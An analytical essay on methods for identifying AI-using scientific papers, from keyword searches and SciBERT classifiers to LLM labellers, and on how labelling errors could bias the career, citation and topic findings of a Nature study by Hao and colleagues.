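- "We asked GPT-4o to find the tumour stage in 12,000 pathology reports. Its answers matched those of two doctors in 94% of cases."

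A search flags the first abstract, which has nothing to do with AI, and misses the second. Adding "GPT" to the list would catch the second, but GPT is also an older abbreviation for a liver enzyme, so the search would also flag papers about hepatitis.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* tested a much longer list of 203 keywords, chosen from 364 terms that the researchers collected from earlier studies. The list had 79.4% precision and 62.1% recall when measured against the labels of the language model that read about 121,500 full texts. Some of the keywords are surprisingly broad, such as "virtual reality", which matched 192,361 papers, and "objective function", which matched 113,739.

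### Classifiers trained on subject labels

CSET wanted a method that did not need experts to keep a list up to date. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2021; first posted in 2020) used the subject tags on arXiv. Authors choose the tags when they submit a preprint, and editors review them. The team counted a preprint as AI if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. Of the 1,060,321 preprints submitted from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 qualified. The team used 80% of the preprints to train a classifier based on SciBERT and set aside 10% for the final test.

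A tag describes a single paper, unlike the venue labels in the Nature study. A physicist who trains a neural network can add the machine-learning tag to a physics preprint. Of the 107,380 AI preprints, 21,710 had a main subject outside the six.

On the test preprints, the classifier reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. CSET's own list of 100 search terms had a precision of 0.76 but a recall of only 0.43. The team also adapted a method from the publisher Elsevier, which had cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797 and fed them into a simple classifier. It did slightly better than the list, with a recall of 0.49. (Elsevier had asked outside experts to help choose the terms, but they could not agree on a common set.)

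CSET's list worked best on preprints from 2019, the year the team wrote it, and got steadily worse for earlier years. A list can therefore fail on old papers as well as new ones, and missing AI use in old papers would make its growth look faster than it was. The SciBERT classifier was also weaker on earlier years, largely because it had fewer examples from them.

The classifier was harder to test outside arXiv. Dunham and colleagues wanted to label 26.7 million publications in Web of Science, which has no arXiv tags to check against, so they looked at what the models flagged in particular journals. The model for the artificial-intelligence tag, for example, flagged 96% of articles in the *Journal of AI Research*. This suggests that the method works for AI journals, but it doesn't show that the method can find a neural network in a cardiology paper. The team claims success only for fields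 that arXiv covers, and arXiv covers little clinical medicine, the largest discipline in the Nature study.

CSET has since updated its AI classifier and moved to language models for some newer topics. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for papers on developing large language models and on designing or making computer chips. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each title and abstract in one sentence, then classified the summary. The method reached an F1-score of 0.93 for language models and 0.79 for chips, and needed far fewer hand-labelled papers than training a classifier. For cybersecurity, the team still trained a model on arXiv tags, which reached an F1-score of 0.77. CSET publishes its labels for all publications in OpenAlex, so researchers who can accept its definitions may not need to build their own classifier.

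### Combining several signals

Lu et al. (2024), in *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, combined three sources of evidence about each paper:

1. SciBERT gives a probability based on the title and abstract.
2. A small decision tree gives a probability based on the paper's Web of Science categories.
3. A search checks for terms that are very unlikely to mislead. The team kept a term only if all 20 randomly chosen articles containing it were about AI.

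A support vector machine then turns the three results into a single label.

The team trained and tested the system on 4,000 articles that two computer science students had labelled by hand, and an expert settled disagreements. The combined model reached an F1-score of 0.943, compared with 0.795 for the best existing search strategy. The search strategy was more precise (0.980 against 0.915) but found only 67% of the AI articles, while the combined model found 97%.

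SciBERT on its own scored 0.911, compared with 0.898 for the original BERT and 0.895 for RoBERTa, another version of BERT. These gaps are small for a test of this size, so Hao and colleagues would probably have gained only a little by using SciBERT. Removing the Web of Science categories made a bigger difference, lowering the combined model's recall from 97% to 91%.

Lu et al. define AI as a technology that uses some form of statistical learning, yet their list of reliable terms includes "ant colony optimization", a search method inspired by how ants find food. Castro Torres and colleagues list the similar artificial bee colony method among their difficult cases because it does not learn from data. Two teams can therefore disagree about whether a paper uses AI even if their programs make no mistakes.

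### Training on hard cases

A classifier can separate obvious examples and still do badly on borderline ones. The US patent office had this problem with its first AI patent dataset. It had chosen negative examples as far as possible from the positive ones, so the training data included few patents near the boundary between AI and non-AI.

*The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) used active learning to fill this gap. A simple model scored the patents, and graduate students in AI labelled ones with scores near 50%, where its predictions were least certain. After every ten new labels, the team retrained the model and selected more patents to label. This produced 1,147 labelled documents. The team gave them extra weight in training so that the much larger set of easy examples would not dominate. They also replaced the older text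 representation with a version of BERT trained on patents.

The old and new methods disagreed about 1.4 million documents, more than half of those that either method flagged. The team hand-labelled 229 disagreements from 2019. On these, the new method had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one.

These figures cover only the patents on which the two methods disagreed, so they show which method was right more often in those cases, not how accurate either method is overall. Exactly one method flagged each of these patents, so each real AI patent among them counts towards the recall of that method alone, which is why the two recall figures add up to 100%. The team also calls the improvement an upper bound, because most of its new training examples came from 2018, just before the test documents.

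In a second check, three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new method had flagged, and judged just 38.67% of them to be about AI. If that held for all 1,113,051 such documents, about 680,000 would be false positives. But the reviewers' individual results ranged from 20% to 59%. Active learning depends on people labelling borderline cases consistently, which these reviewers apparently could not do.

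The patent office releases the raw scores as well as labels at several cut-offs. Anyone who wants fewer false positives can raise the cut-off and see how the results change.

### Language models as labellers

Castro Torres and colleagues labeled 227.9 million works in OpenAlex using Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small language model that they could run themselves. The model first copied the sentences describing the study's methods from each abstract. It then listed the methods in those sentences and marked each one as AI or non-AI. They intended the first step to discard passing mentions of AI, which a keyword search would count.

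The work took about 92 hours on 96 Nvidia A100 chips, or 8,832 chip-hours. At the same rate, labelling the 41.3 million papers in the Nature study would take about 1,600 chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that is roughly $3,200.

The team compared the results with labels from human coders on 911 abstracts and found 83.0% precision and 96.2% recall. After the coders discussed their disagreements with the model's answers, the figures rose to 85.8% and 97.9%. The second comparison favors the model because the coders could see its answers. Typical errors came from reviews that discuss AI without using it and from phrases such as "artificial limb".

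The recall figure is probably too high for the whole collection. The team selected abstracts so that the model's three categories (AI methods, other methods and no methods) were about equally common. This hardly affects precision, but it leaves too few of the papers that the model rejected, which is where the missed AI papers are. The published figures imply that about 1.6% of rejected papers with methods were really AI papers. In a collection where the model flags 3% of such papers, that would be enough to cut recall from 98% to about 62%. The estimate rests on only a handful of missed papers, so the true figure could be quite different. (The paper gives a false-negative share of 6.7% and a false-positive share of 0.88%. Its precision and recall fit these numbers only the other way round, so the team seems to have swapped them.)

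*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* used a larger model, Google's Gemma 2, on full texts. The researchers prompted it to classify whether each paper was related to AI and, if so, whether the paper developed AI or used it. They read 200 papers that the model had flagged and confirmed 195, a check that tests precision but not recall. They also had a newer model, Gemma 3, label 500 papers. The two models' labels matched for 93.6% of the papers on whether they involved AI, and for 27 of 31 on whether they developed or used it.

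The prompt's first question accepts papers that only discuss AI, but its second has no category for them, so the model has to classify an essay on AI ethics as either "development" or "use". Adding "discussion" as a third option would have been easy.

Full texts are also hard to get. The researchers obtained them for only 51% of their supercomputing papers, mostly recent or open-access ones. They kept the keyword list for their main results because it was the only method they could apply to the whole collection.

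A model that reads full texts can count a paper as AI research when its authors only had ChatGPT correct their grammar. Abstracts rarely cause this mistake. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) searched full texts for the names of AI models and found many of them in disclosure statements. In a sample of 150 statements, 71% reported help with preparing the manuscript, and only 9% reported AI as a research instrument or an object of study. The team trained a separate classifier to find disclosure statements.

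### Comparing periods before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can study how chatbots have changed science without identifying which papers used them. They can treat ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as an event that affected everyone, then check whether the literature changed. This approach includes the effects of AI use that authors never mention.

Bao and colleagues, whose team includes Evans, measured the share of abstracts with no null claim in 38,863,847 medicine and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. A null claim is a statement that something had no effect or made no difference. The share of abstracts without one had been falling for years, but it rose after ChatGPT's release, and it rose more in medicine, where AI use is more common. They attribute the rise to language models.

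This design avoids errors in labelling AI use, but it still depends on a classifier that detects null claims using phrases such as "no effect". If chatbots tend to reword these phrases, the measured share could rise even if scientists report just as many null results. The design also cannot separate ChatGPT's effects from those of other changes around the same time, such as the end of the pandemic.

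*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) guards against some of these problems. It measures the breadth of topics in papers, fits a trend to the years 2010–2018, and compares the extended trend with the actual values for 2023–2025. For example, if a measure rose steadily from 50 in 2010 to 58 in 2018, the trend would predict 63 for 2023, and an actual value of 66 would leave a gap of 3 points. The study repeats the procedure with false starting dates in 2017, 2019 and 2020. If these produced gaps of similar size, the gap after 2022 would not be good evidence of an effect.

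The same study also compares subfields where AI was already common with those where it was rare. This comparison does require labels for AI-related papers, but rough ones are enough. The study counts a paper as AI-related if the name of one of its OpenAlex topics contains a term such as "machine learning".

A before-and-after comparison and a study of labelled papers can give different answers and both be right. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites earlier work, based on data ending in 2019, that found more novelty in papers using AI. In those papers, AI was often part of the research method and could make new kinds of analysis possible. A chatbot that helps everyone with framing and writing could instead make familiar ideas easier to repeat.

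### Why the F1-scores cannot be ranked

| Study | Method | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunham and colleagues | 100 search terms | arXiv subject tags | 76% | 43% | 0.55 |
| *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* | 203 search terms | A language model's labels for full texts | 79% | 62% | 0.70 |
| Lu et al. | Existing search strategy | 4,000 hand-labelled articles | 98% | 67% | 0.80 |
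| Dunham and colleagues | SciBERT | arXiv subject tags | 83% | 85% | 0.84 |
| Lu et al. | Combined model | 4,000 hand-labelled articles | 92% | 97% | 0.94 |
| Pairolero and colleagues | BERT with hard cases | 229 disputed patents | 68% | 79% | 0.73 |
| Castro Torres and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 911 abstracts, with extra AI papers | 83% | 96% | 0.89 |

The table's scores don't show that the combined model is better than the patent classifier, because the two were tested on different kinds of documents. The patent office tested its classifier only on disputed cases, while Lu et al. drew their 4,000 articles from 2.5 million selected by a broad search. Their published counts imply that the combined model flagged about 42% of those 2.5 million, but it flagged only 4.4% of a random sample of 2,500 Web of Science articles. Because AI papers are much rarer in Web of Science as a whole, the model's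 precision there could be well below 92%.

The three search lists have F1-scores from 0.55 to 0.80, but much of that range may come from differences between the tests used to score them. The score of 0.875 that Hao and colleagues report may also depend on their test. Only scores from the same test set are comparable, such as the two from Dunham and colleagues. A researcher choosing between methods should run each on the same random sample from the collection they plan to study.

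### Choosing a method

For a long historical trend, a classifier or language model that reads titles and abstracts is the most practical choice, because full texts are scarce for older papers. It should use the same definition and cut-off for every year. Checking its accuracy by decade is important, because a method that misses a larger share of AI papers from 1990 than from 2020 will exaggerate growth. A keyword list is useful as a quick second measure, especially if experts include the terms that were common in each period.

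Estimating current AI use requires the full text of papers, with disclosure statements handled separately, but a random sample of papers is enough. If a team reads 5,000 randomly chosen papers and finds that 8% used AI, the margin of error from sampling is less than one percentage point. With a sample this small, people could also check the language model's answers. Measuring AI use that never appears in the text would still require a survey.

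A study of AI as a scientific tool must separate papers that use AI from those that develop or discuss it. A language model with a clear prompt can do this, preferably with human checks for each category. The Nature study's labels could serve as a first filter. A model running at the speed Castro Torres and colleagues achieved could sort the abstracts of all 310,957 flagged papers into these categories in about 12 chip-hours. That would remove many papers that only discuss AI, but it could not recover any that the study's classifier had missed.

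## How labelling errors affect the study's findings

The team's first preprint, from December 2024, reports noticeably different findings from the *Nature* article.

| | First preprint | *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 67,930,490 | 41,298,433 |
| Flagged papers | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| F1-score against experts | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Papers a year, AI users relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
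| Citations a year, AI users relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| AI users become leaders earlier by | about 4 years | 1.37 years |
| AI papers cover a smaller range of topics by | 4.96% | 4.63% |
| AI papers lead to less follow-on engagement by | 24.4% | 22% |

The matching training counts and F1-scores suggest that the team kept the same trained model, although it may have changed the cut-off. An improved classifier is therefore unlikely to have made the findings more accurate.

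The final analysis uses OpenAlex data from two months after *Nature* received the manuscript, so the team must have rebuilt the collection during peer review. All five final figures already appear in the second version of the preprint, which means the findings changed between the first and second versions.

In that second version, Hao and colleagues describe several choices that affect the career results without affecting any label. They select only papers in English, and they treat scientists with no publications after 2022 as having left academia. They also calculate the time to leadership from a fitted curve. If $\lambda$ is the rate at which junior scientists become leaders, the average time in years is

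$$\bar{t} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 1$$

The fitted rates are 0.158 for AI users and 0.130 for everyone else. If any of these choices was new in the second version, it could have helped to cut the lead from four years to 1.37. (*Nature* makes the referees' reports available, and they may show which changes the reviewers asked for.)

More accurate labels are also unlikely to explain the changes, because only two of the five gaps widened. Random labelling mistakes usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so more accurate labels should have widened all five.

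The 71% fall in the number of flagged papers is harder to explain, because the collection shrank by only 39%. If the team only removed papers from the first collection, the classifier must have flagged about 2.8% of the removed papers, nearly four times the rate among those the team kept. This estimate is rough because the second collection also includes newer papers. Still, there is no obvious reason why a language filter would remove AI papers at such a high rate, so the team may have changed something else as well.

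The last two findings barely changed despite this large drop in flagged papers, which suggests that they do not depend on exactly which papers the team flagged. But both versions share the same systematic mistakes if they used the same model.

### How random mistakes shrink a difference

Suppose AI papers really receive 3 citations a year and other papers 1.5, a difference of 1.5. The classifier has a precision of 80%, so one in five flagged papers is not an AI paper. Among the unflagged papers, 98% are non-AI and 2% are AI papers that it missed. The averages are then:

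- flagged papers: (0.80 × 3) + (0.20 × 1.5) = 2.70
- unflagged papers: (0.98 × 1.5) + (0.02 × 3) = 1.53

The observed difference is 1.17, or 78% of the true one. In general, if $P$ is the precision and $N$ is the share of unflagged papers that are truly non-AI,

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (P + N - 1)$$

If the labels were pure chance, $P$ and $N$ would add up to 1 and the observed difference would be zero.

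False flags matter much more than missed papers in this study. If the ratio that Castro Torres and colleagues found between full texts and abstracts applied here, the true share of AI papers would be 2.8%. With a precision of 80%, the classifier would then miss nearly four in five AI papers. Yet 97.8% of unflagged papers would still be non-AI, because the missed papers would be only a small part of the 41 million.

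Hao and colleagues report that flagged papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than unflagged ones. The table shows how large the true gap would be at three levels of precision, if 2.8% of papers really used AI and all mistakes were random.

| Precision | Share of the true difference that remains | True citation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 115% |
| 80% | 78% | 131% |
| 50% | 48% | 219% |

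Random labelling mistakes would make the reported citation gap too small. They would also understate the loss of follow-on engagement, because it is an average over papers as well. At 80% precision, a reported engagement loss of 22% would correspond to a true loss of about 28%.

### Mistakes that create a difference

The formula works only if mislabelled papers are typical of the group they really belong to. For example, a paper wrongly flagged as using AI would have to receive about as many citations as the average non-AI paper. This assumption is doubtful for some of the papers in the study.

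Papers from AI journals and conferences are the clearest case. They may make up about 10% of all flagged papers, but many of them are not examples of natural scientists using AI. Some machine-learning papers are also among the most cited in all of science.

If all other flagged papers were cited as often as unflagged ones, the papers from AI venues would need to average about 11 times as many citations as unflagged papers to produce the whole 98.7% gap, which seems too high. An average of four times as many is more plausible and would produce nearly a third of the gap.

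A minority of papers seems to drive the difference in average citations. The citation threshold for the top 1% is 152% higher for flagged papers than for unflagged ones, and the threshold for the top 5% is 48% higher. The proportion of papers with fewer than three citations a year is only 2.49% lower among flagged papers. Wrong labels on a few thousand heavily cited papers could therefore change the average considerably.

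Papers from AI venues could also reduce follow-on engagement. A chemist and a cardiologist who use the same optimisation algorithm will both cite the paper that introduced it, but they have no reason to cite each other. If papers from AI venues made up 10% of the flagged originals and had no follow-on engagement, while the other flagged papers had as much as unflagged ones, the average for flagged papers would be 10% lower, less than half of the reported 22%.

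Flagged papers from ordinary science journals can also introduce widely used tools, as the AlphaFold paper did. To find out whether low engagement is specific to AI papers or common to methods papers in general, the team could compare flagged papers with papers that introduce other techniques, such as a new way of staining cells.

### One flagged paper makes a scientist an AI user

Because a single flagged paper is enough, scientists with more papers have more chances to count as AI users. If each paper has a 0.75% chance of a flag, the chance that a scientist with $n$ papers gets at least one is

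$$1 - (1 - 0.0075)^n$$

The chance of being wrongly labelled an AI user is 4% for a scientist with 5 papers, 14% for one with 20, and 53% for one with 100. The rule is therefore more likely to label prolific authors as AI users, even though the study uses it to test whether AI users are more prolific.

An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine 1,000 scientists with ten-year careers, none of whom has ever used AI. Of these, 900 publish one paper a year and 100 publish five. A classifier wrongly flags 0.75% of their papers, at random, as using AI. About 65 of the 900 and 31 of the 100 will have at least one flagged paper. These supposed AI users publish an average of 2.3 papers a year, compared with 1.3 for everyone else, so AI use would seem to be associated with 76% more papers.

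Flags in the real data cluster among scientists who use AI repeatedly, so the effect should be smaller than a fully random model suggests. But false flags may be spread more evenly. If 20% of flagged papers are mistakes, the classifier wrongly flags about 0.15% of non-AI papers. At that rate, a scientist who has written 100 papers without AI has a 14% chance of being counted as an AI user, compared with 0.7% for a scientist who has written five.

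Each false flag also affects several people. Flagged papers have an average of 5.57 authors, and the study counts all of them as AI users.

Mistakes in paper labels can therefore widen the gap in output, although random mistakes normally shrink a difference. The citation gap has the same problem, because scientists with more papers usually receive more citations. AI users receive 4.84 times as many citations and publish 3.02 times as many papers, which works out to about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. Much of the citation gap comes from the number of papers.

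The team could measure the effect of its rule for counting AI users by shuffling the labels among papers from the same field and year, then repeating the comparison. Any gap that remained would come from the rule, not from the use of AI.

Hao and colleagues did repeat the comparison for scientists who had published in at least five consecutive years. In this group, AI users published 2.40 times as many papers and received 3.88 times as many citations. Among those with at least ten consecutive years, the figures were 2.41 and 4.31. The gap in papers is smaller than the original 3.02, as one would expect if scientists with very short publication records had helped to widen it. The check does not remove the problem, though, because a group of scientists who all publish every year still includes some who publish one paper a year and others who publish ten. (The supplement gives these groups as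 52.30% and 18.39% of all researchers, which implies a total of about 2.86 million. This matches neither the 5.4 million in the main comparison nor the 2.3 million in the leadership analysis.)

The rule may also affect the findings about leadership. The study divides junior scientists by whether they have published a flagged paper, and the Methods section does not mention when they published it. If the timing doesn't matter, someone who became a leader in 1995 and published a first flagged paper in 2010 would count as a junior scientist who used AI. Scientists who become leaders tend to stay in research and publish more, which gives them more chances to have a paper flagged.

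This could help explain why 45% of junior AI users became leaders, compared with about 40% of the others. The evidence for that difference is weak in any case, because the team reports P < 0.2 in four of the six disciplines, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

### The matched comparison

To address concerns about who becomes an AI user, the team relied mainly on a matched comparison. The team compared 11,019 scientists whose first flagged paper came in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years but never had a flagged paper. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24.45% more citations a year. When the team matched scientists on early output instead, AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers in year ten. The team found the same pattern for 9,837 scientists who started using AI in their fifth year.

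These gaps are far smaller than the headline ones. AI users in the main comparison publish 202% more papers than other scientists, but the gap in the matched comparison is less than a twentieth of that. The two figures cover different groups and career stages, so they are not directly comparable, but the drop suggests that most of the gap in output reflects who the AI users are and how the study counts them. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a short post on an economics blog, similarly advises readers to treat the headline numbers as specific to their context.

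Even the matched figures may be too high. The comparison group contains only scientists who never had a flagged paper, which depends on what they published after the matching. Suppose two scientists have identical records after three years, then one writes 20 more papers and the other writes 100. If each paper has a 0.75% chance of being flagged, the first scientist has an 86% chance of staying in the comparison group and the second has a 47% chance. The group therefore loses more of its most productive members, which makes the AI users look better. The team could avoid this by comparing AI users with everyone who had no flagged paper by year three, including those who had one later.

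A similar problem has come up in research on chatbots and writing. In May 2026, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet published a comment on the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who counted authors as chatbot users from their first AI-assisted abstract. Two months later, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) addressed "stopping-time selection", a bias that can arise when the date someone becomes a user depends on their own output. As its title indicates, the link between chatbot use and productivity remained. That result concerns different labels, so it does not show whether labelling errors affect the *Nature* study's findings.

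The small size of the comparison group is also puzzling. The collection includes millions of scientists who never had a flagged paper, so finding 11,019 good matches should have been easy. The team may have applied further conditions that the supplement does not describe. The description also does not mention matching by discipline, and scientists in some disciplines both use AI more and publish more than those in others.

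Other errors could make the matched figures too low by making the two groups more alike. Some of the 11,019 may have been flagged by mistake in year three, and some of the 1,926 may have used AI without mentioning it in an abstract.

The matched gap is not evidence about chatbots, whatever its size. The data end in March 2025, so a scientist who had reached their tenth career year by then must have started by 2016 and reached their third year by 2018.

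In the *Nature* version, Hao and colleagues suggest that AI users probably do better because AI improves the modelling and prediction of data in their fields. This could well be true of some users, but the way the study labels people could produce the same gap in output without any such improvement.

### Whether shared vocabulary makes flagged papers look alike

The finding about topics is based on knowledge extent, the distance from the centre of a sample to its farthest paper. The formula for averages does not apply because this distance depends on a single paper.

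Random false flags could hide much of a real narrowing. Suppose that 1 in every 250 non-AI papers is farther from the centre than any AI paper. A sample of 1,000 real AI papers would include none of these. If 200 of the 1,000 were instead non-AI papers flagged by mistake, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them was that far out, and a mislabelled paper would then set the sample's extent.

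A different problem could make the narrowing look larger than it is. The classifier and SPECTER 2.0, the model that gives each paper its position, use the same titles and abstracts. Flagged papers may therefore be closer together partly because they share the language of AI. (This is an inference from the method, not a published finding.)

A simple model shows how this might work. Suppose a paper's position is a mixture of its scientific subject, $t_i$, and a component $a$ that all AI papers share. If the shared component has weight $w$, then

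$$p_i = (1-w)\,t_i + w\,a$$

The shared part is the same for every paper, so subtracting the centre of the sample removes it. Every distance from the centre is then multiplied by $1-w$. With $w$ = 0.0463, the flagged papers would have a 4.63% smaller extent even if they covered the same scientific subjects as the others. SPECTER does not simply add two parts together, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. But 4.63% is a small difference, and a little shared vocabulary might be enough to produce it even if every label were correct.

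Another of the study's results fits this explanation. The team measured the distance from each original paper to the farthest paper that cites it, and found it was 3.46% greater for flagged originals. They concluded that individual AI papers do not narrow the range of research. But most papers that cite a flagged paper are not flagged themselves, so AI vocabulary could make the original look less similar to them. That would explain both the greater distance here and the smaller distances among flagged papers.

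When the team divided the six disciplines into more than 200 sub-fields, AI papers covered a smaller range than other papers in over 70% of them. If this effect came only from wording, it should appear in nearly all sub-fields, so the exceptions suggest that something else is involved or that the measure is noisy in small fields.

The team could test the explanation by repeating the measurement for another technology, such as nanotechnology. It already compared AI with nanotechnology in its analysis of citations, using papers with "nano" in their titles. If those papers also had a smaller extent than others, some of the narrowing would probably come from selecting papers by their vocabulary.

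*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites the 4.63% alongside evidence from specific research settings that AI can also direct attention to less-explored areas. It also describes economic models by Gans in which limited AI encourages incremental work and only sufficiently capable AI encourages more novel research. If Gans is right, one label that covers both principal component analysis and large language models could combine opposing effects.

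### Measuring data abundance with the word "data"

Hao and colleagues explain the narrowing by suggesting that AI research gathers where data are plentiful. They tested four possible reasons why some topics attract more AI than others:

- For topicality, they looked at whether AI and non-AI papers cite each other.
- For original impact, they used citations to the non-AI papers in each topic, along with a score for how far those papers change the direction of later research.
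- For funding, they used 31,115,808 funding acknowledgements from grant records and papers.
- For data abundance, they counted words such as "data" and "dataset" in the titles and abstracts of papers in each topic.

Only data abundance was clearly related to AI use. Their correlation was 0.24 in the machine-learning era, 0.36 in the deep-learning era and 0.43 in the generative era. The correlations for impact and funding were below 0.1.

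Data abundance is also the only one of the four that the team measured with the same titles and abstracts that determine the labels. AI papers often use the word "dataset", so they could raise a topic's data abundance score. Suppose 10% of non-AI abstracts and 60% of AI abstracts contain one of the words used to measure data abundance. A topic in which 1% of papers use AI would score 10.5%, while a topic in which 20% use AI would score 20%. The second topic would seem to have almost twice as much data, even if both topics had the same amount.

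This would matter little for most topics, because AI papers are so rare. It could matter more for the few topics where AI is common, and those topics can strongly influence a correlation. The rise from 0.24 to 0.43 might also come partly from the growing share of AI papers, or from a change in how often AI researchers use the word "dataset".

The classifier could add to the problem if it has learned that "dataset" is typical of AI papers, because it would then wrongly flag more papers in topics where the word is common. A paper can also mention "data" even when little is available, as in "we lack data on this disease".

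Counting the words only in unflagged papers would remove the most direct overlap. The team used only non-AI papers to measure original impact, but does not mention the same restriction when describing data abundance. The team could do even better with a measure that does not use the papers' text, such as the number of datasets that scientists in each topic have deposited in public archives.

### Which robustness checks test the labels

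The supplement has one sentence on how labelling mistakes affect the findings, in which Hao and colleagues infer from the high F1-score that the effect is minimal. The F1-score cannot establish this, because it does not show which papers the classifier mislabels or whether those papers have unusual citations, authors or topics.

Besides the repeats on Web of Science papers, on the generative era and without reviews or editorials, the team tested the findings in several other ways:

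- It changed the number of years without a paper after which a scientist counts as having left academia, from three to two and then to four.
- It reduced SPECTER's 768 dimensions to 135, which keeps 90% of the variation between papers, and repeated the comparisons of topics and distances.
- It replaced the ordinary straight-line distance between papers with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between their positions.
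- It divided topics into ten tiers by impact, funding, data abundance and other factors, then compared flagged and unflagged papers within each tier.

The findings held in every check, so they are unlikely to come from one odd choice of database, document type or distance measure. But all these checks use the original labels, so none of them tests whether the findings would hold with different labels.

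Only the comparison with the twelve experts tests the labels themselves, and the team did not use its results to work out how labelling errors affect the findings. For example, it could have used the experts' answers to estimate how much these errors shrink each difference, or checked whether wrongly flagged papers receive more citations than other non-AI papers.

The most useful check would be to repeat the analysis with labels from a different classifier. CSET's published labels would suit this because its classifier was trained on subject tags instead of venues and should make somewhat different mistakes. The team could also keep its own classifier and try several cut-offs, or leave out every paper from the AI venues used in training. If the narrowing of topics stayed near 4.63% in all of these tests, labelling mistakes would be an unlikely explanation for it. The team would still need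 to test the effect of AI papers' shared vocabulary separately, because any classifier that uses titles and abstracts will tend to select papers with similar wording.
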